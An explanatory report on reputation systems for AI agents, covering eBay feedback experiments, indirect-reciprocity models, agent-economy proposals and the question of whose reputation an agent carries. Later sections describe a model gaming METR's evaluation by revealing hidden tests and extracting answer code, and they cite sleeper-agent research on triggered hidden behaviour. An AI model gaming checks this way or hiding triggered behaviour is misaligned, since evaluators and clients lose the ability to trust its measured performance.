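# Reputation systems for AI agents: scoring behaviour, slow recovery and access thresholds

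## What a reputation system does

A reputation system records how participants in a market have behaved, turns each record into a score, and shows that score to anyone choosing a partner. The best-known example is eBay's feedback system, in which buyers and sellers who will probably never meet rate each other after a sale. Researchers now propose the same kind of system for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions and make transactions on someone's behalf. Each agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and profits from it.

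Suppose a firm needs revenue figures extracted from several hundred company filings, and a stranger's agent offers to do it. The firm knows nothing about the operator and cannot see which model the agent runs on or what instructions it follows. It may not discover that some of the figures are wrong until it has paid for them and used them. Buyers on early auction sites had a similar problem. In a shop, a customer can "squeeze the orange", as Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) put it in *The value of reputation on eBay*. Online, the buyer usually had to pay before receiving the goods. Buyers who bear that risk offer less, so sellers of good merchandise can't get a fair price and leave. The market shrinks, and bad sellers make up a larger share of those who remain.

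### Informing and sanctioning

Reputation helps in two ways that are easily confused. It shows clients how agents have behaved in the past, which gives them some chance of telling good agents from bad ones. It also discourages operators from cheating, because they know future clients will see it. Economists treat the first as a problem of adverse selection, which concerns who is in the market, and the second as a problem of moral hazard, which concerns what they do once hired.

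If an agent is careless because its underlying model is weak, ratings will not make it more careful. Its record is useful only as information, which lets clients avoid it. When an operator can deliver good or bad work at will, a hundred good jobs prove that the operator can do the work, but whether the next one goes well depends on what the operator would lose by defecting, that is, by breaking the agreement or harming the client for gain. An honest error is not defection, and the threat of a bad rating deters it only to the extent that more care would have prevented it.

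Reputation information is useful only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and on eBay it did. Resnick and colleagues examined transactions from one day in February 1999. Among sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings, those with no earlier complaint received a neutral or negative rating in 0.71 percent of sales (21 of 2,948), compared with 2.5 percent (7 of 280) for those with exactly one. Seven cases is a small number, but the difference is statistically significant. A single complaint is much less informative in a long record. Among sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one old complaint had no detectable predictive value in the sample.

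The sanction works only if losing a good record costs a seller more than the cheating brought in. This requires buyers to pay more to a seller with a good record than to one with no record.

### One turn of the loop

A reputation system links behaviour, evidence, score and access in a loop, as eBay's did before 2003. The behaviour of a seller of old postcards, for example, was how accurately she described a lot and how promptly she posted it. The evidence came from buyers, who could rate her 1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment, but only after completing an auction with her. Her score was the number of distinct users who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one, and the site showed it on every page where she offered something for sale. Bidders used the score to decide whether to bid and how high, which determined her access to business. The extra income from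 a good score then influenced her behaviour, because she had something to lose if she left a torn corner out of the next description.

Each step in this process loses a little information. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback, which is more than pure self-interest would predict, since rating a stranger takes time and earns nothing, but it leaves half the sales unrecorded. Sellers got a negative on only 1 percent of sales. Nearly all of them may have been honest, or many buyers may have been too polite to complain, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

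An agent could be in her place. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents producing a financial report. One searches for filings and market news, another extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a third runs code to work out the trends. A coordinating agent assigns the jobs and writes the summary. The third agent's operator might have registered it as a data analyst.

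- **Behaviour.** The agent computes the trend from the figures it received, or it invents the two missing quarters. It keeps to the database tables the job needs, or it copies others.
- **Evidence.** The coordinating agent, or someone checking on its behalf, notes what happened. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based agent markets, would record for each job whether the agent finished on time and whether it kept to the rules.
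- **Score.** An algorithm combines these signals into a reputation score, a number or set of numbers that summarises the agent's recorded behaviour. *The Agent Economy* wants a separate profile for each type of task, because an agent that reviews code well may write badly.
- **Access.** Better-rated agents get more requests and more valuable ones. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of such markets, makes demand depend on how good the record is and also on how much evidence stands behind it, which this report calls track record depth. A perfect score from three jobs should not open the same doors as a perfect score from three thousand.
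- **Back to behaviour.** The operator earns more and has more to protect. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agent economies, spells out how this feeds on itself: honest work raises reputation, reputation raises the reward for each job, the operator can spend the money on better capability, and the agent then qualifies for higher-value missions. The same machinery runs in reverse towards exclusion.

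The two loops differ at the access step. On eBay, access depended on the opinions of many bidders, and a seller with a poor score could still list her postcards and accept whatever they offered. A platform for agents can set an access threshold, a minimum score or record that an agent must meet to get a class of work. *AgentCity* sets a reputation floor for missions. It also prevents financial transactions from changing the score, so an agent cannot buy, trade or transfer reputation.

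A reputation score is less certain to influence an agent's behaviour than a person's. The postcard seller reads her score and cares about it, but an agent may not take its score into account when it acts. If it doesn't, the incentive works only through an operator who changes the agent or its instructions.

### What a good record earned on eBay

By the mid-2000s at least fifteen studies had tried to measure how much a good record was worth on eBay, nearly all by comparing the prices that different sellers got. Most found that buyers paid more to better-rated sellers, and a few found no effect. All of them had trouble isolating the effect of ratings, because experienced sellers have higher scores but also write better listings, answer emails faster and perhaps stock better goods.

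Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having one person act as every seller. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in vintage postcards on eBay and had a net feedback score above 2,000, with one negative rating. He created seven new seller identities with no feedback and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, with starting prices from about 5 to 50 dollars. A random device determined which lot of each pair he listed under his established name and which under a new one. The two lots appeared two weeks apart, each new identity had its own email address and page layout, and Swanson gave every buyer the same service. The experiment took twelve weeks. He accidentally gave two pairs unequal starting prices, so the analysis covers the other 198.

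Under the established name, 63 percent of lots sold, compared with 56 percent under the new names. Results differed in 139 pairs, and the established name did better in 81 of them. Taking the unsold lots into account, the team estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 percent more to the established seller.

The experiment is well designed, but its estimate is fairly fragile. The result is significant in a one-sided test (p = .044), which is reasonable because theory predicted the direction, but the ordinary 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to roughly twice the estimate. The team also could not rule out another explanation. People who had bought from Swanson before accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on his established listings and only 11 percent on the new ones, so some of the premium may have come from customers who remembered him rather than from the public score.

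At the median selling price of 14.99 dollars, the premium comes to 1.23 dollars a lot. A seller who kept one 15-dollar payment, shipped nothing and had to start again without a record would lose more than 15 dollars in premiums after roughly a dozen further sales. The premium was therefore a serious incentive for Swanson, who listed dozens of items every week, but not for someone clearing out an attic. This estimate assumes that one theft would wipe out the record, which it would not. Resnick and colleagues say they do not know how often a seller could cheat before destroying a strong reputation, or whether eBay's premium was large enough to deter cheating in general.

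In a second, smaller experiment, the team bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. They then ran 35 more matched pairs, each comparing an identity that had negative ratings with one that had none. Lots sold 40 percent of the time with negative ratings and 46 percent without, a difference well within chance. When prices differed, the sellers with negative ratings got the higher price slightly more often. With 35 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The team guessed that buyers never saw the complaints. The listing page showed only the net score, which barely differed, and the details were a click away. Another study of eBay, by Cabral and Hortaçsu, supports this guess. It found that the share of negative ratings began to affect prices only after 2003, when eBay started to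 display it beside the score.

So the loop can fail even when the evidence is in the database. Here the evidence was good, since an early complaint more than tripled the risk of trouble on the 1999 figures, but buyers did not act on it. Software clients could at least read the whole record every time, if their operators tell them to.

### Honesty among strangers

When the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to be honest because the other can retaliate. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. But the postcard seller's next buyer is someone other than the one she might cheat. Among strangers, the reward for treating someone well has to come from a third party, which is called indirect reciprocity.

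The standard model comes from *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). Players meet in random pairs, a potential donor and a recipient. The donor can give up a payoff *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. Helping raises the donor's image score by one point and refusing lowers it by one, while the recipient's score doesn't change. Each player has a threshold *k* and helps if the recipient's score is at least *k*, so players with a very low *k* help everybody and players with a very high *k* help nobody. At the end of each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff.

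In one simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, 100 players had 125 meetings per generation, an average of 2.5 per player, so the same two players hardly ever met twice. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. After 166 generations, every surviving player followed the rule *k* = 0, which means helping anyone whose record is not negative. Cooperation won even though players could not expect repayment from those they had helped.

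That simulation let every player see every score. When players know only some of the scores, Nowak and Sigmund derive a condition that cooperation cannot do without. Write *q* for the probability that a player knows the other's score. Then

*q* > *c*/*b*

A player who refuses to help saves *c* now, but with probability *q* the next potential donor knows about the refusal and withholds a benefit of *b*. Roughly, refusing leaves the player worse off when the expected loss, *q* times *b*, is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed 25 percent for refusing to be the worse choice. At 20 percent, the refuser saves 1 and loses an expected 0.8, so refusing is still the better choice.

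Paid work is not the same as a gift, so the formula applies to a market only in structure, not number for number. Here *c* is the operator's gain from cutting a corner, and *b* is the future business at risk. A rating that few prospective clients look up therefore deters very little, however accurate it is. If a single defection brings in more than all the future business it endangers, even full visibility will not deter it, because *q* cannot go above 1.

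The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When Nowak and Sigmund allowed random mutations in strategy, their populations cycled. Discriminating players drove out defectors, then indiscriminate helpers spread among the discriminating players, which let the defectors return. The scoring rule is also flawed because it marks down everyone who refuses to help, including a player who refuses to help a known cheat. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports that later theorists found cooperation under this rule does not stay stable once players sometimes fail to give help they intended to give. Ohtsuki and Iwasa then searched systematically for rules that survive such errors and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*, partly defended the simple score. In their model, it can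 sustain cooperation, provided that each individual's social network changes over time.

The same dispute arises in the design of agent ratings. A score that counts only completed jobs would penalise the data-analysis agent for turning down a client who wanted the figures falsified.

### The proposals for AI agents

Reputation for AI agents was on the research agenda before there was much of a market to apply it to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a programme for AI research on cooperation and named reputation systems among the tools to build. It lists reputation both as an institution, with other arrangements that help whole populations cooperate, and as a commitment device, with contracts. Reputation's role as a commitment device is another form of the sanctioning function, since others have some reason to believe a promise from a party with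 a good name to lose.

By September 2025 the proposals had become more concrete. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, predicts that agents will trade with one another faster than human supervisors can follow. It calls for a reputation system in which the long-term benefits of good standing outweigh any immediate gain from deceit. A marketplace would issue an agent a signed digital certificate saying, for example, that it had completed a transaction. The agent would keep the certificate, and later clients could check the signature. An agent's reputation would be a portfolio of such certificates from many issuers. The agent could carry them from one platform to another, auditors could inspect them, and regulators could revoke them. The signature proves only who issued a certificate, so a client would still have to decide whether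 to trust the issuer.

*Distributional AGI Safety* followed in December 2025, from a team that overlaps heavily with the first, and it has a different worry. Its authors think that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, with no single system possessing it, and they want the market between the agents to work as a safety barrier. Access that depends on reputation is one component among many, alongside circuit breakers, monitoring and insurance. The paper makes three demands that bear directly on reputation:

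- **A legal owner.** Each agent needs a persistent cryptographic identity, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, before it may enter the market. The same goes for agents that other agents create.
- **Rapid blocking.** When an agent breaches trust, the system should shut it out quickly and automatically. That could mean revoking its credentials, freezing its deposits and flagging its whole transaction history for review.
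- **A stake.** Before an agent accepts a high-consequence task, it must place a deposit in escrow, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

The stake fills the gap left by the inequality, because it gives the agent something to lose today even when its future business is worth little.

The second and third demands are hard to reconcile with the difference between defection and honest error. A block that takes effect within seconds limits the damage a treacherous agent can do, but it stops the data-analysis agent just as quickly for misreading a table. Negligence is harder still to handle, because it covers honest errors that more care would have avoided, and someone has to decide how much care was due. The paper leaves that decision to an AI overseer without specifying how much care is enough. It acknowledges that this work is at an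 early stage and calls for prototypes of several market designs, beginning with narrow and controllable uses.

The demand for a legal owner supports the other two because blocking an agent achieves little if its operator can register a new one the same day.

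## Whose reputation it is: operators, models and copies

An operator who registers a new agent the same day escapes the block because the bad record belonged to the old agent's name. Had it belonged to the operator, a new name would not have helped. eBay had the same weakness, since nothing in the feedback on Swanson's seven new seller accounts connected them with him. Still, there was usually one person behind an eBay account, who wrote the listings, packed the parcels and kept the money. Behind an agent's account there are several parts that can change independently, and a score could attach to any of these:

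- the model weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training;
- the configuration, meaning the model together with the prompt, tools and memory that determine how the agent behaves;
- one running copy of that configuration;
- the account, which is the name or cryptographic key the agent trades under;
- the operator.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws similar distinctions and adds that an agent has no legal standing except what a person or organisation delegates to it.

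### Five places to attach a score

Suppose four things happen to the data-analysis agent from earlier. Its model supplier replaces the model without telling anyone. The operator rewrites the prompt. The operator runs a thousand copies at once, and one of them duplicates client records that the job did not need. Finally, the operator sells the agent, including its account, to another firm.

| Score attaches to | Silent model update | Changed prompt | One bad copy in a thousand | Sale to a new owner |
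|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Record restarts, if anyone notices | Score misses the change | Every operator using the model shares the blame | Score stays the same |
| Configuration | Record restarts, if anyone notices | Record restarts, even after a trivial edit | All thousand copies share the blame | Score stays the same, though the owner's motives may differ |
| Running copy | Record ends with the copy | Record ends with the copy | Only the bad copy takes the blame | Buyer gets almost no record |
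| Account | Old score covers new behaviour | Old score covers new behaviour | Every copy on the account shares the blame | Buyer gets the seller's score |
| Operator | Operator answers for a change it may not know about | Operator answers for its own edit | Operator answers for all copies | Seller keeps its record and the buyer brings its own |

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that cloud providers routinely change their models without notice. An account then keeps its score, although the evidence for that score came from a different model. A prompt can change behaviour just as much. The paper cites a finding that assigning a persona through the prompt can make a model's output up to six times as toxic, without any change to the weights.

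When one copy of an agent misbehaves, the incident is evidence about the configuration it runs, so blaming only that copy wastes information. A model can respond differently to the same input, so if a thousand copies run the same configuration on similar work, any of them might have done it. If someone hijacked the copy by hiding instructions in a document it read, the other 999 would probably have followed them too. Scoring the model's weights, however, spreads the blame too widely. Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a score for the weights would hardly separate one agent from its competitors.

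Punishing a single copy doesn't deter anyone either. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both to deter them. A thousand copies doing the same operator's work are like this second pair, because shutting one down leaves 999 to finish the job. Identifiers for single copies are still useful to investigators. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals for them, including one that would distinguish one conversation with a model from another, but says it is too early to know whether they will work at scale.

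The sale is a different problem because the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Its record is still good evidence of what it can do, but the new owner may have bought the account to use its reputation to commit one large fraud. Used social media accounts are already traded, and older ones sell for more. A commentator in the Press Herald put the price of a verified account from 2009 at about 900 dollars. *AgentCity*'s ban on trading reputation would not obviously stop this, because someone who buys the whole account doesn't need to transfer the score.

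A client who wants to know how well an agent will do the job should look at the record of its configuration, but one who wants to know whether anyone has a reason to keep it honest should look at the operator. The account is only a label connecting the configuration to the operator, and it is reliable only if the record shows when either one changes.

Work on agent identity, by contrast, tends to favour labels that survive change. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues against tying an agent permanently to a device or a model instance, since the agent should remain recognisable and accountable when those are replaced. That is sensible for routing messages and tracing responsibility, but an account-level score already survives every replacement. A client also cannot recognise the operator from an agent's behaviour. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether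 an agent keeps to its declared identity when the underlying model changes, explicitly leaves aside whether two runs belong to the same party.

### The argument that agents cannot have a reputation

Hu and colleagues go much further. They think that language-model agents cannot support a reputation system at all, whatever the score attaches to. Their paper, for the FAccT conference in June 2026, is a conceptual argument built on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It starts from eight conditions that they consider necessary for reputation to work:

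1. Persistent identity: the party that earned the ratings is still the one trading under them.
2. Behavioural continuity: past conduct predicts future conduct.
3. Iteration: the same parties interact repeatedly, so the future matters to them.
4. Memory: both the rated party and the community keep a record of what happened.
5. Observability: third parties can see the behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
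6. Sanction sensitivity: a bad reputation hurts, and the hurt changes behaviour.
7. Costly identity: starting again under a new name is expensive.
8. Social learning: others see the punishment and adjust their own conduct.

The next premise is that people meet these conditions because they have bodies that persist, suffer and can't easily be duplicated. An agent has no body, and Hu and colleagues describe four ways it fails to meet them.

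An AI agent has no fixed boundary, because the operator can replace any of its parts. It has no consistent character, because its persona depends on text that anyone with access can rewrite, and the persona also drifts in long conversations. It has no lasting memory of its own, because the model's weights stay fixed during use and whatever the agent remembers sits in an external store that the operator can edit or wipe. In a "virtual jail", for example, an agent told in its context that it has been punished may write a contrite reply and promise to reform, but the lesson is lost when the context resets. Nor is the agent unique, since a fresh copy can replace a punished one within seconds.

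An agent that has replaceable parts and can be copied for free lacks a persistent and costly identity. If its persona is unstable, it also lacks continuity, and without memory it can't respond to sanctions or learn socially. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, because the score attaches to a name but the personality behind it may differ each time.

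They also describe three ways of laundering a reputation. In config-swap laundering, the operator keeps the well-rated account and changes the configuration behind it. In clean-slate laundering, which the older literature calls whitewashing, the operator drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. In fork laundering, someone clones a well-rated agent, modifies the clone and profits from its resemblance to the original. Earlier research has shown that an outsider can reproduce a machine-learning model's behaviour just by querying it.

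Whether each of these tricks works depends on what the score is attached to. An operator who swaps the configuration keeps a score attached to the account, but a score attached to the configuration would restart. A clone gains nothing from the original account's score because it trades under another name, but it could benefit if clients judge agents by how they behave or which model they resemble. Whitewashing works against any score that isn't tied to the operator.

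Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents and can do harm. Clients give riskier work to a highly rated agent, and when something goes wrong, people blame the score instead of an operator whom a regulator could reach. They propose constraining and monitoring agents in real time to make reputation unnecessary.

### How well the premises hold up

Some of the eight conditions are stricter than the theory behind them requires. Nowak and Sigmund's simulated players had no feelings and learned nothing from punishment. Cooperation spread only because unsuccessful strategies died out. A market can select in a similar way if clients stop hiring badly rated configurations and operators stop running them. The agent then doesn't have to feel a sanction or learn from anyone else's. The same two parties don't have to meet repeatedly either, as the simulation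 also showed. The rated party only has to keep returning to the market. Persistent identity, predictable behaviour and costly names are still necessary, because selection can't work on a record that stops applying or that its owner can throw away.

Companies have reputations without having bodies, which challenges the premise about bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on human bodies, since shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. They seem to concede most of their argument here. If a company can have a reputation because people bear the consequences of what it does, an agent can derive one from the people who bear the consequences of what it does.

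A restaurant can change its chef and keep its name. Diners still rely on the name because the owner chose the new chef and will lose customers if the food gets worse. An agent's lack of a fixed boundary is likewise less troubling because its operator chooses the changes and will lose business if the agent gets worse. The comparison is weakest when a supplier changes the model without the operator knowing. The operator then needs a way to keep the model version fixed, or to retest the agent before it takes on more work.

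An agent's inconsistency can be mild or serious. In the mild form, an agent fails at random on, say, 2 percent of its jobs. Individual failures are unpredictable, but the failure rate is stable, so a score can estimate it. A client who wants correct revenue figures needs only steady work, even if Hu and colleagues are right that developers' efforts to stabilise a persona only confirm that there is no real self underneath. In the serious form, an agent behaves well until some trigger appears. Hu and colleagues cite research on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to do this, in which the hidden behaviour survived safety training. A record of ordinary jobs can't reveal a trigger that never appears in them. The objection to reputation is right in this case, but it applies equally to any other method that relies on watching past behaviour.

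The strongest reply to the objection about memory is that the operator remembers. It knows why income has dropped, and it can read the complaints, rewrite the prompt, change the model or withdraw the agent. A later section covers the experimental evidence on whether agents themselves react to sanctions. On copying, Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make it uneconomical to run many false identities, but they object that this moves the burden from reputation to economic regulation. That is true, but a market can use deposits and reputation together.

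### What it takes to hold the operator responsible

Most of these replies depend on the operator, an answer that Hu and colleagues discuss directly. They accept that it works today, at what they call Level 1, when a company with a name and address usually runs the agent. At Level 2, delegation chains grow longer and the human at the end takes the blame with little understanding or control. At Level 3, there is no human at the end, for example because another agent created the agent or because somebody abandoned it while it was still running. They think the market is heading towards Levels 2 and 3. For Level 3, they cite real experiments, such as agents on a blockchain that breed and control their own wallets, but they give no estimate of how common these are.

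A platform can keep Level 3 agents out by refusing an account to any agent without an owner, as Tomašev and colleagues want. Level 2 agents are harder to deal with because they have an owner, but that owner may not be much use. The operator can take the place of the missing body only if several conditions are met.

Someone has to know which operator an agent belongs to, and often no one does, even inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared access keys. They also found no deployed standard for checking a chain of delegation with more than one link. Some of the confusion will be deliberate. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an agent risks liability, and so has a reason to make its actions hard to trace.

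The operator also has to be within reach, and a court may be unable to reach one that is abroad, dead, insolvent or impossible to find. But an operator that nobody can sue still loses future clients because of its bad reputation, as long as the platform recognises it when it comes back.

The operator must also be able to influence the agent's behaviour. Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for a murder committed by an employee but could never act against the employee. The company often can't foresee such a crime, and an operator may be just as unable to foresee what its agent will do. They conclude that the law must also act on AI agents directly. This is less of a problem for reputation, because clients can go elsewhere without proving fault. An operator that can't predict its agent's behaviour still loses business, which gives it a reason to choose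 a more predictable agent. But the threat of losing business can't prevent harm that no operator could have avoided by choosing or testing agents better.

The operator must still have more to lose than to gain by defecting. *Tempting the Agent* counts what it takes to build a new identity as part of that loss. If a new identity takes little to build, only the loss of reputation deters the operator, and that loss may be temporary.

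### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Economists studied identities that are easy to replace long before there were AI agents to use them. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a market can sustain quite a lot of cooperation even when anyone can change names freely, but only if established players treat newcomers badly.

Seminar slides by van Deursen, also called *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, set out the model. In each period, players meet in pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1; if both defect, each gets 0. After every period, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the history of every name.

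When names are permanent, a lenient rule is enough to deter cheating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone in good standing, and they defect for one period against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period. A cheat gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next period, a loss of 2. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the expected loss is 1.8, which is still more than the gain. When players can change names at will, a cheat can return as a newcomer and lose nothing, because everyone cooperates with him.

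The remedy is to make it unpleasant to be new. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer must cooperate, and the veteran defects with probability *q*. This makes being a newcomer worse than being a veteran in two ways. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and then loses 2 if the veteran defects. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and gets an extra 1 by defecting. The total difference is *q*(2 − α). A cheat is still in the market next period with probability 1 − α, so cheating for a gain of 1 does not pay if

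(1 − α)(2 − α)*q* ≥ 1

This leaves out rare mistakes and assumes a large market. If α is 0.1, *q* has to be at least about 0.585. An honest newcomer then expects a payoff of about −0.05 in her first period, compared with 1 if everyone had trusted her. Averaged over the whole population, the dues reduce the gains from cooperation by a fraction α/(2 − α), or about 5 percent.

A cleverer rule helps only slightly. For example, the market can skip the dues after a period in which nobody defected. But veterans must always do enough better than newcomers to make a good name worth keeping, and defecting against newcomers is the most efficient way to create that gap. A much harsher rule needs no names: everybody stops cooperating for ever after the first defection by anyone. This sustains full cooperation if nobody makes mistakes, but a single mistake or malicious player ends all cooperation. Agents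 make honest errors, so this rule is useless for them.

For agents, the dues are newcomer probation, a period in which an identity without a record gets only low-value work. Probation hurts an honest operator with an excellent new agent as much as a returning cheat, because the platform can't tell them apart. The model's payoffs are arbitrary, and its 5 percent figure is not a forecast for a real market. One bad period is enough to deter cheating in the model only because a cheat gains just 1. If an agent can steal the equivalent of a year's income, probation has to cost the thief about that much.

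Probation also has to last a long time, however many jobs the agent completes. Hu and colleagues warn of "speed washing", in which an agent completes thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours and then uses the record to commit one large fraud. A 500-job requirement would have kept a new eBay seller busy for months, but an agent might meet it in a few hours.

### Fees, owners and resets

Newcomers can pay an entry fee instead of serving probation. In theory a fee is better, because it only transfers value, while mistreating newcomers destroys it. But someone has to decide where the money goes. If the market shares it among existing players, they have a reason to stay longer than they should, and players with short careers subsidise those with long ones. If the market doesn't share it, the fee must be high enough to deter the richest cheat. In van Deursen's illustration, a given sum matters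 a hundred times less to a wealthy player than to a poor one, so a fee that deters the wealthy player keeps the poor one out altogether. A stake, the deposit that Tomašev and colleagues want for risky tasks, is easier on honest operators because they get it back, but unlike a fee, it requires someone to establish misconduct.

Another remedy is to allow each person only one name. In Friedman and Resnick's version, an intermediary gives each player a once-in-a-lifetime identifier for a given market and doesn't reveal whose it is. Players who refuse to use one reveal that they are untrustworthy. This prevents whitewashing while keeping players anonymous. Ford and Strauss similarly argue that online accountability fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each gets one online persona. Moore (2018)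 likewise separates the durability of an identity from the use of a real name. This remedy is hard to apply to agents because most operators will presumably be companies, and one person can own many companies.

A system that binds each agent to a legal owner must therefore trace ownership to the people behind the company. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property and be sued, and only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. A client would then have a responsible owner and assets to seize. Hu and colleagues call the idea a constructive complement to their own, though they say it rearranges liability without making the agent answerable for its reputation. An owner can also change the agent's configuration without telling anyone. If the new version is worse,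 the owner's record will suffer only after clients have had worse results.

Attestation, a cryptographic proof of which configuration is running, is meant to address this gap. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes to tie a running agent to fingerprints of its model and behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a record of who is liable for it. Hu and colleagues favour zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an operator prove that the configuration is unchanged without revealing the prompt. Such a proof would expose a swapped configuration but do little against whitewashing. It also can't guarantee good conduct, since the same configuration may respond differently at another time.

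Once a platform can detect changes, it has to decide which ones matter. Hu and colleagues think agents can't have a reputation, yet they want any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. Taken literally, this would prevent a reputation from forming. An agent that saves a note after every job changes its memory each time, so its record would never cover more than one job. They acknowledge that the right level of detail is an open question. Ignoring memory altogether wouldn't solve the problem either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, warns that an agent which retains information across sessions may stop behaving as it did when someone approved it.

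A platform could reset the score only after material changes, such as a new model or access to new tools, and test for gradual drift. Even so, each reset would turn an established agent into a newcomer that has to pay its dues again. Friedman and Resnick's model helps to estimate the loss. If newcomers make up 5 percent of the market, the dues reduce the gains from cooperation by about 2.6 percent. If frequent resets raise that share to 25 percent, the reduction is about 14 percent. Resets would also give operators a reason to delay updates, including those that fix safety problems.

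Platforms could make updates less of a setback by keeping separate records for the configuration and the operator. Only the configuration's record would restart after an update, so a platform could give a new version from an operator with a long clean history a shorter probation than an agent from an unknown operator. An operator that abused the shorter probation would damage the standing of every other agent it runs.

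## What can be observed: service quality, cooperation and safety

A record of a configuration or an operator can contain only what somebody noticed. Suppose the data-analysis agent finishes a job. The client can see that the spreadsheet arrived on time with the right columns. The platform has logs of which database tables the agent opened and when. An automated judge, usually another language model instructed to grade the work, can compare a sample of the figures with the filings. If someone hires an auditor, the auditor can search the logs for tables the agent had no reason to open.

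| Behaviour | Evidence | Who can see it | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service quality | Finished jobs, rework, test results, disputes | Client, automated judge | Plausible errors, and work that passes a test by cheating |
| Cooperation | Kept agreements, truthful reports, restraint with shared resources | Counterparties, platform | Harm to outsiders, and the reason for a broken promise |
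| Safety | Staying within permissions, incidents, audit findings | Platform, auditor | Rare events, concealed events, and conduct that changes under observation |

### Service quality

Finished jobs are easy to count, but they show only that the agent delivered something. Rework requests are better evidence, because a client who sends figures back has checked them and found a fault. Disputes are rarer and usually more serious. But both depend on clients checking the work. A client who hired an agent to avoid reading several hundred filings is unlikely to read them afterwards, so a wrong but believable revenue figure may never be noticed.

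A platform can test an agent by mixing filings whose correct figures the platform already knows into the agent's work and checking the results. These tests don't depend on the client's patience, but they measure quality only if an agent has to do good work to pass them.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test set as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.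 In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
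| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The model's work is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust, and they account only for the cheating attempts it detected. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules, so a platform that can't detect cheating can't reliably measure quality.

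An ordinary client sees only the model's answer, whereas METR could also read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR thinks the wording of the task and the prompts in the test setup can affect the cheating rate, so the rate may not carry over to paid work.

METR's standard rule also discards information useful to a reputation system, because it gives the same mark to a model that tried to steal the answers and to one that tried honestly and got stuck. That is reasonable for a capability estimate, since neither model solved the task. But a client choosing an agent would want to know whether it had cheated or just failed, so the record should list detected cheating separately from failed work.

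### What clients' ratings leave out

The other way to learn about quality is to ask clients, who usually give very positive ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that the median eBay seller had 100 percent positive feedback and the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21 percent. A seller with 98 percent positive feedback was therefore in the bottom tenth.

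Filippas and colleagues studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Between early 2007 and May 2016, the average rating of workers rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars out of five. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 percent.

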